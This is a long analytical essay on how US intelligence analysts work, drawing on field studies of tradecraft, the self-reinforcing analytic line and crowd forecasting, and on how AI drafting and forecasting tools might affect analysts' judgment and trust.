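Johnston's clearest evidence about analytic tools comes from the same complaints. One analyst said the office had simulations and Bayesian tools, which update a probability as evidence arrives, but daily reporting left no time to use them. Others said the same of red teams, in which colleagues argue from an adversary's point of view, and of structured comparisons of rival hypotheses. The agency had already bought or built these methods. The analysts did not say the methods were bad, but ignored them because nobody rewarded the hours it took to use them.

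Analysts won't necessarily ignore AI tools for the same reason. The older methods added work to an assessment, whereas a chatbot that drafts a paragraph removes some. If time matters most, analysts will readily adopt tools that speed up the writing and neglect tools that make them reconsider their judgment, even when one system can do both.

### Too much information and too little access

Secrecy slows analysts down in a different way. Johnston described a trade-off in which opening up information gives analysts more to work with but also makes it easier for an adversary to learn what the agencies know. He drew this as two crossing curves and believed that the agencies leaned too far toward secrecy. The curves are notional, since he did not measure where they cross, and he said the theory needed controlled experiments.

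Nolan's colleagues complained of having both too much information and too little access. Privacy SOS's *Spy agency insiders agree*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, quotes many of her interviews at length. The site chose these interviews to argue that the agencies should shrink, so they may be gloomier than the rest. An analyst who had worked at the CIA's own counterterrorism center just after September 11 remembered getting perhaps a thousand emails a day. People forwarded everything "out of self-defense," and everyone glanced at every message "out of mortal terror of missing something." A manager advised Nolan, "You might as well just send it to be safe."

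The growing volume of information also led the agencies to split it into more databases, each with its own users. As a result, a report could be in the system and still not reach the person who needed it.

Analysts sometimes used these barriers against each other. One told Nolan that a colleague had "compartmented" her out of a paper she had written, moving it into a restricted category she had no permission to read, and then finished it alone. Another analyst said, "information sharing is when YOU give ME your data." The Federation of American Scientists article also describes tension between the center and its analysts' home agencies, which kept some of their data from the center. Nolan concluded that employees' loyalty to their home agencies was stronger than the center's efforts to build a culture of sharing.

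AI search could help with the flood of email, since software can process a thousand messages without tiring. It does much less about restricted access, because a search tool that respects permissions can draw only on what its user may see. If the best source on X's palace guard is in a category closed to the analyst on X, the tool will produce a fluent summary that omits it and gives no sign that anything is missing.

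Secrecy also affects how much weight analysts give a source. Most of those Johnston interviewed considered secret material more meaningful than public material. They used public sources to fill gaps in their picture and secret ones to test it. Johnston objected that secret reports come from a few kinds of source and pass through fixed channels, so they tend to resemble one another and make a poor test. This preference has probably weakened. In the Statecraft interview, Johnston says acceptance of public sources has improved greatly since then. If some of the old preference survives, analysts may discount an AI forecast built from news articles and take the same forecast more seriously once it appears on a classified network.

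### Learning the job from other people

Analysts call their methods tradecraft, a word borrowed from spies. Johnston disliked it because it suggested a mystery that only initiates could learn. He counted at least 160 analytic methods in use and found no body of research showing which worked best for which problem. New analysts learned their methods from older ones, so how well they learned depended on whether they happened to get a good mentor. Much of what experienced people knew was lost when they retired. Training varied, and some agencies had only recently begun to offer a basic course.

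Nolan writes that when she was new, her supervisors told her not to expect to publish anything for several months, perhaps a year. Access to some classified systems could take six months, and much of what she had to learn was not written down. One CIA analyst blocked in a senior official's car because nobody had explained that employees were supposed to leave their keys on the left rear tire during some construction work. The official could not get to a briefing.

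Johnston and Nolan differ about how much of this knowledge can be written down. Johnston thought much of it could be. Analysts told him they looked for anomalies, matched patterns and weighed evidence, and he argued that these were ordinary procedures that could be spelled out and tested by others. Many of his interviewees resisted the idea, pointing out that they could not run experiments and did not produce their own data. Johnston replied that science requires only a method explicit enough for someone else to repeat and refute, not a laboratory. Nolan gives more weight to tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not pass on. She thinks researchers need to have worked as analysts because analysts develop a sense of what seems right by doing the job.

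The disagreement matters for AI because a model trained on papers and databases can learn the skill recorded in them but will miss any that appears only in the conversations that precede a paper. In the Statecraft interview, Johnston suggests getting around this by having software follow analysts through their daily work and training exercises and build a "digital twin" of how each one makes decisions. Colleagues could then consult the twin after the analyst retired. He expects the security and computer departments to object strongly, and he does not think the twin would be better than the analyst.

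### How the analytic line reproduces itself

Older analysts pass on their conclusions along with their methods. New analysts get these conclusions by "reading in," which means reading what the agency has already written about the account. Suppose the CIA has written for years that X's army backs the prime minister, and a new analyst takes over. The process Johnston describes in the book and the later interview would go like this:

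1. The analyst reads the old papers first. When a question arrives, Johnston's interviewees told him, they check what the agency has already said before they sort through new reports.
2. The papers give the analyst a picture of X in which the army is loyal, and the analyst looks through the day's reports for that pattern.
3. Reports that fit go into the draft easily. A report of colonels complaining in private needs explaining, and the draft is due this afternoon.
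4. The analyst tries out the answer on colleagues, some of whom wrote the old papers.
5. The draft goes to reviewers, who may be the same people who approved the old papers.
6. The agency publishes the new paper, which joins the file that the next analyst will read.

The result is one more paper saying that the army is loyal, although nobody has tested whether it is. This can mislead analysts. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the army is loyal, and one intercepted call is twice as likely to occur if it is loyal as if it is not. That call should raise the probability to two-thirds. But if five papers all rest on the same call and the analyst treats them as independent evidence, the analyst doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or about 97%. In the official vocabulary, the judgment has gone from "likely" to "almost certain" without any new evidence.

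Johnston thinks that most of this is unconscious. Analysts accept a set of hypotheses and then look for evidence that fits, which is also the quickest way to work. But he found that some of it is deliberate. An analyst who reverses a judgment expects to lose the trust of the colleagues who shared it, and the agency fears that policymakers will see the change as incompetence and stop listening. One interviewee said of a judgment that the agency had already briefed, "I can't go in there and change it now." Another had once disagreed with the agency's line in a paper and was now "more careful about that."

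Johnston had seen something similar in operating rooms, where junior staff would not warn a senior surgeon who was about to make a mistake. He admits that his earlier research could have biased him. But his account of analysts does not depend on the comparison, because the interviewees described both the reading and the pressure in their own words.

Reading in usually helps. Johnston says that existing assessments are very often accurate and that an analyst who ignored them would repeat old mistakes. In the Statecraft interview he compares constant disagreement with the line to betting against the stock market every day. The bet pays off eventually, but the bettor needs a lot of money to last until then, and agencies have never had the staff to work that way. But people judge intelligence agencies mainly by the unusual occasions when the line was wrong.

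Analysts also repeat this process more often than they have to. Johnston says CIA analysts commonly changed accounts every two or three years because the agency wanted generalists and promoted them into management. They had to read in again after each move. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau may keep one account for a whole career and read in only once. Such an analyst may remember how thin the evidence behind an old paper was, but can also grow attached to the established view.

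Since Johnston's fieldwork, Directive 203 has called for analysts to explain changes of judgment, so an analyst can now present a change of line as good practice. But Johnston still describes the old process in the later interview. The rules make a change easier to explain, but the author of the old paper may still take it badly.

Technology has also given analysts more people to ask. For *How A-Space is Shaping Analysts' Work*, Dixon (2009) interviewed 20 analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency about A-Space, an online workspace that analysts from different agencies shared. She found that its main benefit was to bring different ways of thinking to complex questions. These came from other people, whom the software made easier to reach. In the case of X, the analyst could have asked someone outside the group that wrote the old papers. Dixon's study was small and exploratory, and the agency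 ran it on its own staff, but it is direct evidence about analysts using a new tool.

### Lessons collected

An agency can also correct its analytic line by reviewing where it was wrong. Johnston's book recommended more of this, and he later started the CIA's lessons-learned program and ran a similar one for the Director of National Intelligence. His recollections in the Statecraft interview are the best available account of how the CIA program went, but they come only from the person who created it.

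The CIA had employed historians since the 1950s, but they preferred to write about events decades old, and few people were systematically studying recent events. Johnston modeled his program on the Army, whose units discuss what went wrong after each training exercise and then repeat the exercise. Part of the program was central, and part encouraged offices to hold their own reviews.

He thinks it made people more thoughtful about their profession. He is less sure the institution learned, and says "lessons collected" or "lessons archived" would be a better name. In 2005 he sounded more hopeful, reporting that 71% of the people he interviewed thought resistance to systematic improvement had fallen significantly since September 2001.

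Analysis is also harder to review than an Army exercise, where the unit sees the result the same day and everyone who took part is still there. If an analyst stays on an account for two years and makes six-month forecasts at a steady rate, a quarter of the forecasts will come due after the analyst has moved on. The successor, who has just finished catching up on the account, has little reason to go back and score them. Johnston says the best analysts he saw all kept score of their own judgments anyway, but as a personal habit, so the agency did not necessarily learn from it.

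### When software rewards speed

AI tools could take over some of the sorting and drafting, and so relieve the shortage of time that Johnston's interviewees complained about. Whether analysis improves depends on what analysts do with the time they save.

*Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, argues that digital platforms favor work that is quick and easy to read, which gradually makes it harder to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, thinks the effect comes from how the systems work, not from anyone's intention. He also says that it seldom causes an immediate error, so an agency could go a long time without noticing. This is a practitioner's argument, not a field study, but it closely matches what analysts told Johnston about daily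 reporting two decades ago, when one complained that "velocity isn't a substitute for quality."

Suppose an AI tool cuts the time it takes to write a short item from three hours to one. The analyst can spend the other two hours investigating the subject further or writing two more items. If managers still promote people for the number of items they write, analysts will write more items until managers expect three a day, and the tool will have left no extra time for thinking.

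Budgets may make this worse, because extra published items are easy to show to Congress. In the Statecraft interview, Johnston imagines asking congressional committees for money to free two hours of each analyst's day from routine tasks, and expects them to ask what they would get for it.

Faster drafting could also have the opposite effect. Once anyone can produce a competent paragraph in a minute, managers can learn little about analysts from how many they submit, and may have to look for another measure. The two field studies give no reason to expect a quick change. The analysts Johnston interviewed already thought that counting items was a poor measure, but the counting continued.

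The agencies will also find it hard to tell whether the tools have improved their judgments. Johnston warned that without a common standard for analysis, nobody can assess the effect of a new method or technology. An agency will know immediately that its analysts are faster with AI, but it cannot know whether they are right more often unless it knows how often they were right before.

AI may also weaken the apprenticeship through which analysts learn their job. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note by a professor at the National Intelligence University, argues that generative AI has begun to change how analysts think and decide without anyone having approved the change. When AI is a co-author, she writes, junior analysts may have less of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them to understand problems and develop judgment. She presents this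 as a risk, not a measured effect. But if Johnston and Nolan are right that people learn the job mostly from one another, the risk is serious. Analysts learn when a manager returns a bad draft, and they lose that chance if a tool fixes the draft first. The loss would appear only years later, when those junior analysts were reviewing drafts themselves.

Reading in could change the most. A chatbot with access to the agency's past papers can summarize the line on X in seconds, but a new analyst who reads only the summary will learn the conclusion without the caveats or the old dissents. If the same tool then drafts the next assessment from those papers, the first three steps take a minute and involve hardly any human thought. The tool could also list every paper that relies on the same intercepted call, or write the strongest case that the army will desert the prime minister. Analysts told Johnston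 that they had no time for that kind of work. Lack of time may soon no longer be a reason to skip it, but they would still have to take the result to the colleagues who wrote the old papers.

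## Why did US agencies make so little use of accurate crowd forecasts?

The analysts Johnston interviewed left simulations and other methods unused, but nobody could say whether using them would have improved the analysis. Crowd forecasts, which combine many people's estimates into one probability, are a better test because researchers measured their accuracy. From 2010, US intelligence agencies paid to produce them in two ways, through a prediction market on their own classified network and a tournament among outside research teams. Both produced accurate forecasts, yet analysts almost never cited them in finished intelligence. This is the closest precedent for what analysts now face with AI forecasts, because here too the number came from a system and not from a colleague.

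### How a crowd produces a probability

An earlier attempt at crowd forecasting had already failed in public. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, developed a market in which people could invest in the outcomes of geopolitical events. The agency shut it down the same year amid a controversy about betting on national security, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022).

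In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research arm, and an office under the Director of National Intelligence opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. Only government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join. They traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

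Suppose a share in the market cost 60 points and paid 100 points if country X's government fell by June, and nothing if it survived. An analyst who put the chance of a fall at 75% would expect 75 points back from each share, so she would buy, pushing up the price. A colleague who put the chance at 50% would sell, pushing the price down. The price settles when nobody with points to spend expects to gain by moving it further. If it settles at 66 points, the market's forecast is a 66% chance that the government falls by June.

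A prediction market's price depends on how much people trade as well as on what they believe, so a cautious expert moves it less than a confident one with many points. Ciocca and colleagues warn that markets can reward good timing more than accuracy. One official told them there was "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified market.

A poll asks people for their probabilities directly, without trading. IARPA's tournament, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, ran from 2010 to 2015. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes how five university and industry teams looked for better ways to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited volunteers from the public, trained them to use base rates and avoid common biases, put them into teams, and identified the most accurate as superforecasters.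 Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) also credit response scales that allow finer distinctions than a short list of words.

The project then weighted people's answers by their track records. In a simplified example, three volunteers put the chance that X's government falls at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the one who said 80% counts double because they have the best record. Each probability *p* is converted to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The weighted average is 1.01, which converts back to 73%. The last step multiplies the average log odds by a number above one, which moves the forecast away from 50%. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.51, or a forecast of 82%.

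Pushing the forecast further from 50% makes sense because each volunteer has only part of the evidence and so tends to stay too close to the middle. It is justified only if the volunteers know different things. If all three had relied on the same intercepted call, the forecast should have stayed at 73%. In the official vocabulary, the multiplier alone would have changed the forecast from "likely" to "very likely."

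### Was the market more accurate than the analysts?

Ciocca and colleagues give the best-known figure about these two systems, that the Good Judgment Project beat the classified market by 25 to 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a common misconception that this result shows amateurs using public information beating professionals with access to secrets. Part of the gap came from the method of combining answers, since the project's weighting algorithm tends to do better than a market regardless of who takes part. To separate the effect of the forecasters from that of the algorithm, IARPA would have needed to run the same weighted poll on cleared analysts.

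The comparison between the market and ordinary analysis matters more here, but it is harder to make because analysts' reports seldom contain numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) got around this by turning passages from 41 reports into 99 questions. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014, and each was a consensus of expert analysts from several agencies. In their invented example, a report warns that one armed group might seek to confront another's militia, and the question is whether fighting between the groups will kill at least 100 people in one week before January 1, 2014. Of the 99 questions, 71 were about this precise and 28 kept the vaguer wording of the reports.

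The questions went onto the market. Five experienced analysts who did not take part in the market gave their own probability for a question, read the report behind it, and estimated the probability the report implied, first on its own and then in light of later news. Stastny and Lehner compared the error of these estimates with the error of the market price on the day each analyst answered. The error is the gap between the forecast and what happened, so a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.30 if the event occurs.

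| Forecast | Average gap from what happened |
| --- | --- |
| Market price | 0.302 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.371 |
| What the report implied, allowing for later news | 0.394 |
| What the report implied | 0.416 |

The market's lead over the reports was too large to put down to chance. Traders' access to newer information probably doesn't explain it either, although the questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports were published. If newer information had produced the lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. Instead, it was largest (0.170) on questions posted within 35 days and almost gone (0.017) on those posted after more than 50. It is unclear why the lead shrank.

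A bigger problem is that each report's "forecast" was the probability a reader inferred from it, and readers sometimes inferred very different ones. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. Readers' own opinions also influenced these estimates, though Stastny and Lehner judge the effect small. On the squared measure, the readers' unaided forecasts were not significantly worse than the market's, so some of the reports' apparent weakness may come from the difficulty of turning prose into a number.

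But a policymaker faces the same difficulty. The forecast that matters for a decision is the one the reader takes away, and the reports did badly by that measure.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of pooling many opinions. Traders chose which questions to forecast and when, while report authors usually work on what they are assigned and are accountable to managers for the result. People who volunteer for a forecasting market probably like making numerical forecasts and may be better at it.

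Neither set of forecasts was good in absolute terms. Four of the 15 events that the market put at around 70% happened, as did 8 of the 24 that readers thought the reports put at around 70%. Adding up the study's counts, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. A 0% forecast for every event would have had an average error of 0.18, lower than that of either set.

A forecaster who always gave odds near zero would be useless for warning, but could score well on the average gap between forecast and outcome. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected gap is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is smallest at *q* = 0 whenever *p* is below one half. Stastny and Lehner also used the Brier score, which does not reward this, and got substantively the same results. Still, part of the market's advantage seems to be that it gave low odds more often. It put 68 questions below 40%, compared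 with 48 for the reports as readers interpreted them. Analysts who write about a danger may leave readers thinking it more likely than the analysts do.

Analysts hardly cited the market, which is strange because it gave better forecasts than readers got from some of the agencies' most respected reports, and each forecast was a number that anyone could check later.

### Ten to twenty citations

By the time its funding ran out in 2020, the market had collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, although only several hundred took part regularly. One official told Samotin and colleagues that finished reports had cited its output just 10 to 20 times in total. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the number is small compared with the hundreds of analyses that the National Intelligence Council alone could produce in a year. Finished reports may never have cited the tournament's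 forecasts. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put a poll result into a finished report.

The market also lacked a permanent owner. IARPA's job is to develop methods, so it needed a "transition partner" to run the market and feed its forecasts into analysis. The National Intelligence Council took on the role and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mandate, and no other office took over the market.

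To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people from the State and Defense Departments, Congress, the National Security Council staff, the military and the intelligence agencies between June 2021 and May 2022. The median interviewee had 12 years of government experience. The researchers took five possible explanations from earlier scholarship and counted how many interviewees gave answers that fit each one.

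| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Number out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 |
| Policymakers' lack of interest | 56% | 14 |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | 12 |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | 2 |

"Bureaucratic politics" covers several obstacles that interviewees described. They said that analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and that no agency was responsible for bringing new analytic methods into use across the intelligence community. One said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Another called crowd forecasting disruptive because it gives a junior analyst's estimate as much weight as a senior analyst's. Some mentioned fear of leaving a record of mistakes.

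Interviewees attributed the lack of interest to forecasts that seemed too technical, came without the reasoning behind them, or had no bearing on the decisions policymakers had to make. Many thought a senior "champion" could change this, because analysts would supply the crowd forecast if an undersecretary asked to see it in every report.

Doubts about the market's accuracy came partly from ignorance. A former analyst said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all," and had assumed its users didn't have enough to do. The agencies had given him little reason to think otherwise. Stastny and Lehner published their comparison in 2018, eight years after the market opened. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that the agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their own estimates, so an analyst who heard that the market was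 accurate had nothing to compare it with. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the agencies resist such measurement and prefer to have critics review the analysis.

### How far to trust the interviews

The interviewees were not typical. Samotin and colleagues recruited people they knew through forecasting projects or academic work, then people those contacts recommended, and all of them had firsthand knowledge of crowd forecasting. Ciocca and colleagues also report on 25 interviews, and nearly identical quotations suggest that the two papers draw largely on the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Most interviewees in the paper by Ciocca and colleagues said they preferred percentages to words. This seems to conflict with the finding that policymakers dislike numerical probabilities,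 unless the interviewees were describing other people.

The percentages also come from a question about remedies. The researchers asked how to move new crowd forecasting programs from research into permanent use, and treated the answers as explanations of what had gone wrong before. Someone asked how to keep a program running will naturally say that it needs a powerful sponsor, whether or not the last program ended for lack of one.

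The coding was also generous. An answer counted toward an explanation if any of the three researchers still thought it was relevant after they had discussed their disagreements, and the average interview counted toward 1.8 explanations. With only 25 people, the differences among the top three obstacles could easily be due to chance, but the gap between those three and the bottom two is much too large for that.

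Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions, and that a consensus can be wrong. They argue that perceptions matter anyway, because officials choose methods based on what they believe about them. They also call policymakers' lack of interest the most fundamental obstacle. Their counts don't support that ranking, since slightly more people mentioned bureaucratic politics, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. If policymakers asked for the forecasts, analysts would have a reason to use them and some agency would have a reason to pay for them.

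### Answers to questions nobody asked

Perhaps policymakers ignored the forecasts because they had no use for them. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that the designers had worked to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" and favored questions with measurable answers over questions that mattered for policy. Another said that most big decisions don't depend on whether an event's chance is 20% or 40%.

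Whether the difference between 20% and 40% matters depends on the decision. Suppose an official is deciding whether to evacuate embassy staff from a country, and being caught in a coup would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation. Evacuating is worthwhile if the chance of a coup is above 10%, so forecasts of 20% and 40% lead to the same order. If a coup would be only three times as bad, the threshold is about 33%, and the difference between 20% and 40% changes the decision. The interviewee was in effect claiming that such cases are rare, and the interviews contain no evidence either way.

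The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Whether X's prime minister will leave office by June 30 is a good market question because anyone can check the answer. But the official may want to know whether a public statement of support from Washington would keep the army loyal, or who would take over if it didn't. A market can cover some of this with separate questions on the chance of a coup if Washington speaks out and the chance if it stays silent. But only one of those conditions will occur, so nobody can ever score the other forecast. IARPA knew about this problem. Conditional forecasts were among the tournament's original aims, and from 2017 to 2021 IARPA ran a separate program on forecasting what would have happened under different conditions.

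Two interviewees wanted future questions to come from the National Security Strategy or the National Security Council's own tasking, which suggests they thought earlier questions had not. Ciocca and colleagues similarly conclude that some earlier programs advanced the science without a clear user in mind. They recommend letting policymakers submit questions and having an editor fix the wording.

The argument explains the policymakers' behavior better than the analysts'. Even if the official had no use for a 66% price on X's government, the analyst writing about X had to give a judgment about the future anyway, and could have used the price to check a draft judgment of "roughly even chance." The lack of any reward for using the market seems to better explain why analysts did not use it even where it bore directly on their work.

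### Should analysts have to cite the forecast?

One solution is to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees about this requirement, and 60% were in favor. Supporters thought visible disagreement would improve the analysis, and one said it would make it harder for people to politicize or cherry-pick a judgment as it moved up the hierarchy. Another interviewee doubted that anything short of a legal requirement would work.

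Opponents of a requirement expected analysts to comply without thinking. One said that it would reward "checking a box" and would not show that forecasts were useful. Another feared that people would take the exercise less seriously if they had to do it. A third feared that a requirement would provoke resistance and damage the method in the long run.

The question combined two duties with different effects. If analysts must cite the forecast, every report on the topic will include a line such as "the prediction market puts this at 66%," which readers will soon skip. A duty to explain disagreement adds work only for analysts who differ from the market. Ciocca and colleagues report that nearly all of their interviewees supported requiring analysts to explain disagreement, though officials found compulsory citation too rigid.

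An analyst who thinks the chance is 50% could avoid writing an explanation by changing the draft to "likely." Some traders would then take that draft as confirmation of their price. The analytic line already perpetuates itself this way, and the rule could make it worse. Analysts could guard against this by recording their own probability before they see the market's. Stastny and Lehner's readers similarly gave their own view before opening each report.

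Directive 203 would probably allow such a rule without much change. Samotin and colleagues suggest treating crowd forecasts as one form of the alternative analysis the directive already requires. The practical obstacle is smaller. According to one interviewee, the market was difficult to cite in a way that met the rules for documenting where a judgment came from.

### Attempts since 2020

In fall 2021 Morgan Muir, a Deputy Director of National Intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting capability the next year. Ciocca and colleagues describe the plan, called INFER, as three platforms. The University of Maryland and a software company, Cultivate Labs, opened the first, a public site, in February 2022. Two more, for civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, were due later that year.

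The public site is the only one that clearly opened. RAND, the nonprofit research institution that took over INFER in 2024, says the program had hoped to add classified sites in the future. RAND renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative and, in RAND (2025), set out to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. In December 2025 a team member was still teaching the method in the OECD's *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (2025). RAND has since shut the platform down. The archive holds 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, about as many forecasts as the classified market drew.

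There is no public evidence that any US agency now runs a replacement for the classified market. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo to an incoming administration, urged ODNI to resume its work on crowd forecasting, and *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, by Stratman, Patel and Scannell, makes a similar case. RAND's current approach is more modest. In May 2026, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, proposed fitting forecasting into techniques analysts already know, such as red teams and scenario planning.

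Britain started a government-wide platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. By April 2021, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and the total reached 19,000 by November. Ciocca and colleagues suggest it as a possible model. But these figures measure participation, and low participation was not the problem in the US. The classified American market had more than three times as many forecasters, and hardly anyone used the results. To judge Cosmic Bazaar, one would need to know how often its forecasts appear in British assessments.

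Ukraine may have gone further in using crowd forecasts. A July 2026 column in Jewish World Review describes Glimt, a poll that the Swedish Defense Research Agency runs with the Ukrainian government. It sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers directly to Ukrainian intelligence. An intelligence service that asked for forecasts during a war is presumably more likely to read them, though the column does not show that they have changed a decision.

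Ciocca's interviewees estimated, on average, a 74% chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. They made that forecast in 2021 and 2022, so it could still come true.

### What changes when the forecaster is an AI

The best AI systems now score so well that accuracy is no more likely to be the main obstacle to their use than it was for crowd forecasts. AI forecasts share some of the crowd's other problems, because they also give analysts a number that doesn't depend on rank, and analysts would need an accepted way to cite it.

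An AI system can explain its forecast in a paragraph within seconds, whereas crowd forecasts came with more rationales than an analyst on deadline could read. RAND's forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales for their 200,901 forecasts, and one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees complained that neither the market nor the tournament systematically summarized the reasoning. A short explanation may help AI forecasts get into reports, but if it is fluent it can also make a bad forecast more persuasive than a market price alone would.

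AI also answers immediately, whereas a market needs someone to write the question and enough people to trade on it. An official who asks about X in the afternoon and has a meeting the next morning can't wait for that. An AI system can take the question in the official's own words, along with follow-ups about what happens if Washington suspends aid. That would address much of the complaint about irrelevant questions, but it would also produce many more forecasts that nobody can ever score.

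Analysts had to go to a separate system to use the market, but an AI drafting tool can suggest "likely" in the sentence they are writing. Few interviewees blamed difficulty of use for the market's failure, so convenience alone might not lead analysts to cite AI forecasts. But analysts can use a suggested sentence without citing anything, so a count of citations would miss most of an AI forecast's influence. The count of 10 to 20 citations was a reasonable measure of the market's influence because a price on a separate site seldom got into a report by accident.

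AI has the senior champions that crowd forecasting lacked. Ratcliffe and Ellis have publicly committed the CIA to AI tools, but neither has publicly asked to see an AI's probability next to the analyst's. The interviewees thought a champion of crowd forecasting should make the same kind of request for crowd forecasts.

A crowd also differs from a single AI system in that its members have read different things and make different mistakes, which is why combining their answers helps. If analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency all ask the same model the same question, they may bring the same 70% estimate to the coordination meeting and mistake their agreement for three separate judgments.

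## How does specialization affect an analyst's trust in a machine?

Suppose an AI system estimates a 70% chance that country X's government will fall. An analyst who has followed X's army for fifteen years can challenge that estimate, and might do so even when it is right, while one who took over the account last month has little basis for doing so. Which of them will use the estimate better depends on how well experts forecast and how people treat advice from a machine. Researchers have measured both, though rarely inside an intelligence agency.

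### The paradox of expertise

Johnston's 2005 book for the Center for the Study of Intelligence has a chapter on the "paradox of expertise." People become experts by storing many cases. A chess master has spent 10,000 to 20,000 hours on the game and knows about 50,000 patterns. A trainee radiologist sees around 40 cases a day, or about 48,000 over a four-year residency. Experts work faster than novices, make fewer mistakes and notice when information is missing. But a chess master who has never played poker is a novice at poker.

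The same training makes it harder for analysts to see what lies outside their field. In Johnston's example, a country is spending more on technology, chemical supplies and research. An economist may fit the figures into a familiar spending pattern and move on. A chemist would recognize the ingredients of a particular chemical agent, but would not know whether the spending was new. The agency combines what they know only if the economist guesses that a chemist might care. Otherwise it misses a possible weapons program, even though nobody has made an obvious mistake.

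Specializing in one account therefore helps an analyst judge routine change. A specialist on X's army can tell whether a reshuffle of generals is normal or a purge. But if the government falls because a drought in a neighboring country has doubled the price of bread, that specialist may be among the last to expect it. In the Statecraft interview, Johnston says that the more "hyper-focused" analysts are on one topic, the less likely they are to expect a different topic to affect it, and that the trouble often comes from that other topic.

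He considered putting specialists together in teams, but perhaps one case in a hundred would concern both the economist and the chemist, and the rest of the time they would drift back to their own work. The CIA also struggled with how to mix experts with novices, who "would try anything because nobody told them they couldn't." A general-purpose AI model could play part of the novice's role, since its training data covers both bread prices and armies. But a specialist is most inclined to dismiss links that come from outside the field.

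### Are subject experts good forecasters?

Researchers have compared experts with simple statistical models since the 1930s. By Johnston's count, more than 200 experiments in different fields show that the models forecast at least as well as the experts. This held even when the experts had more information about the case. One explanation is that people weigh the same evidence differently from one month to the next.

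Johnston gives two exceptions. Experts who see the model's result and use it tend to do about as well as the model, and experts who have important information the model lacks do better than it. The classic illustration is a judge who has gone to the theater every Friday for ten years. A model that has only this record will predict with near certainty that she will go this Friday. Someone who knows she broke her leg on Thursday will correctly forecast that she won't.

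Intelligence agencies exist largely to find facts that a tool may lack, and such a fact can justify overruling the tool. But experts can also see exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a specialist overrules it on 20 of them. If she picked those 20 at random, she would expect to lose 16 correct answers and gain 4. To break even, she must place 10 of her 20 overrides on the tool's mistakes, which means finding half of all its errors in a fifth of the questions. She has to be more selective when the tool is more accurate. If it gets 90 right, she must catch all ten of its errors with her 20 overrides just to break even.

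The results of the older experiments may not apply well to politics. Several of those Johnston cites concern admissions to graduate or medical school and the diagnosis of brain damage, where there are many similar cases with known outcomes, whereas X's government may have fallen twice in thirty years. But the models in those studies were simple formulas. A current AI system can search the news, and would find the judge's broken leg if a newspaper had reported it. The specialist's remaining advantage is knowing facts that are secret or unwritten, and understanding what the written ones mean.

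A mistake Johnston made shows how much that last kind of knowledge can matter. In 1989, as an American student untrained in Chinese studies, he expected the Tiananmen Square protests to end in a compromise. Years later he and his wife interviewed hundreds of people in and around Beijing. Many associated angry students with the Red Guards of the Cultural Revolution, and feared a return of that disorder more than they objected to the army's violence. A Chinese academic's 1987 survey of 1,373 people had already pointed in this direction. Only 10% defined democracy as electing leaders or limiting their power, while 25% chose guidance from the center. Johnston tells the story as a warning against assuming that foreigners think like Americans. It does not show that China specialists forecast the crackdown, but a system that relied on American news reports in May 1989 would probably have produced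 the same wrong forecast he did.

### How people take advice from machines

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a machine's advice in favor of human judgment even when the machine is more reliable. The opposite error, automation bias, is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, either by acting on bad advice or by failing to act because no alert appeared.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed people the forecasts of a statistical model, a human forecaster, both or neither, and then asked them to choose which to bet on. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human, and they forgave the human's mistakes more easily.

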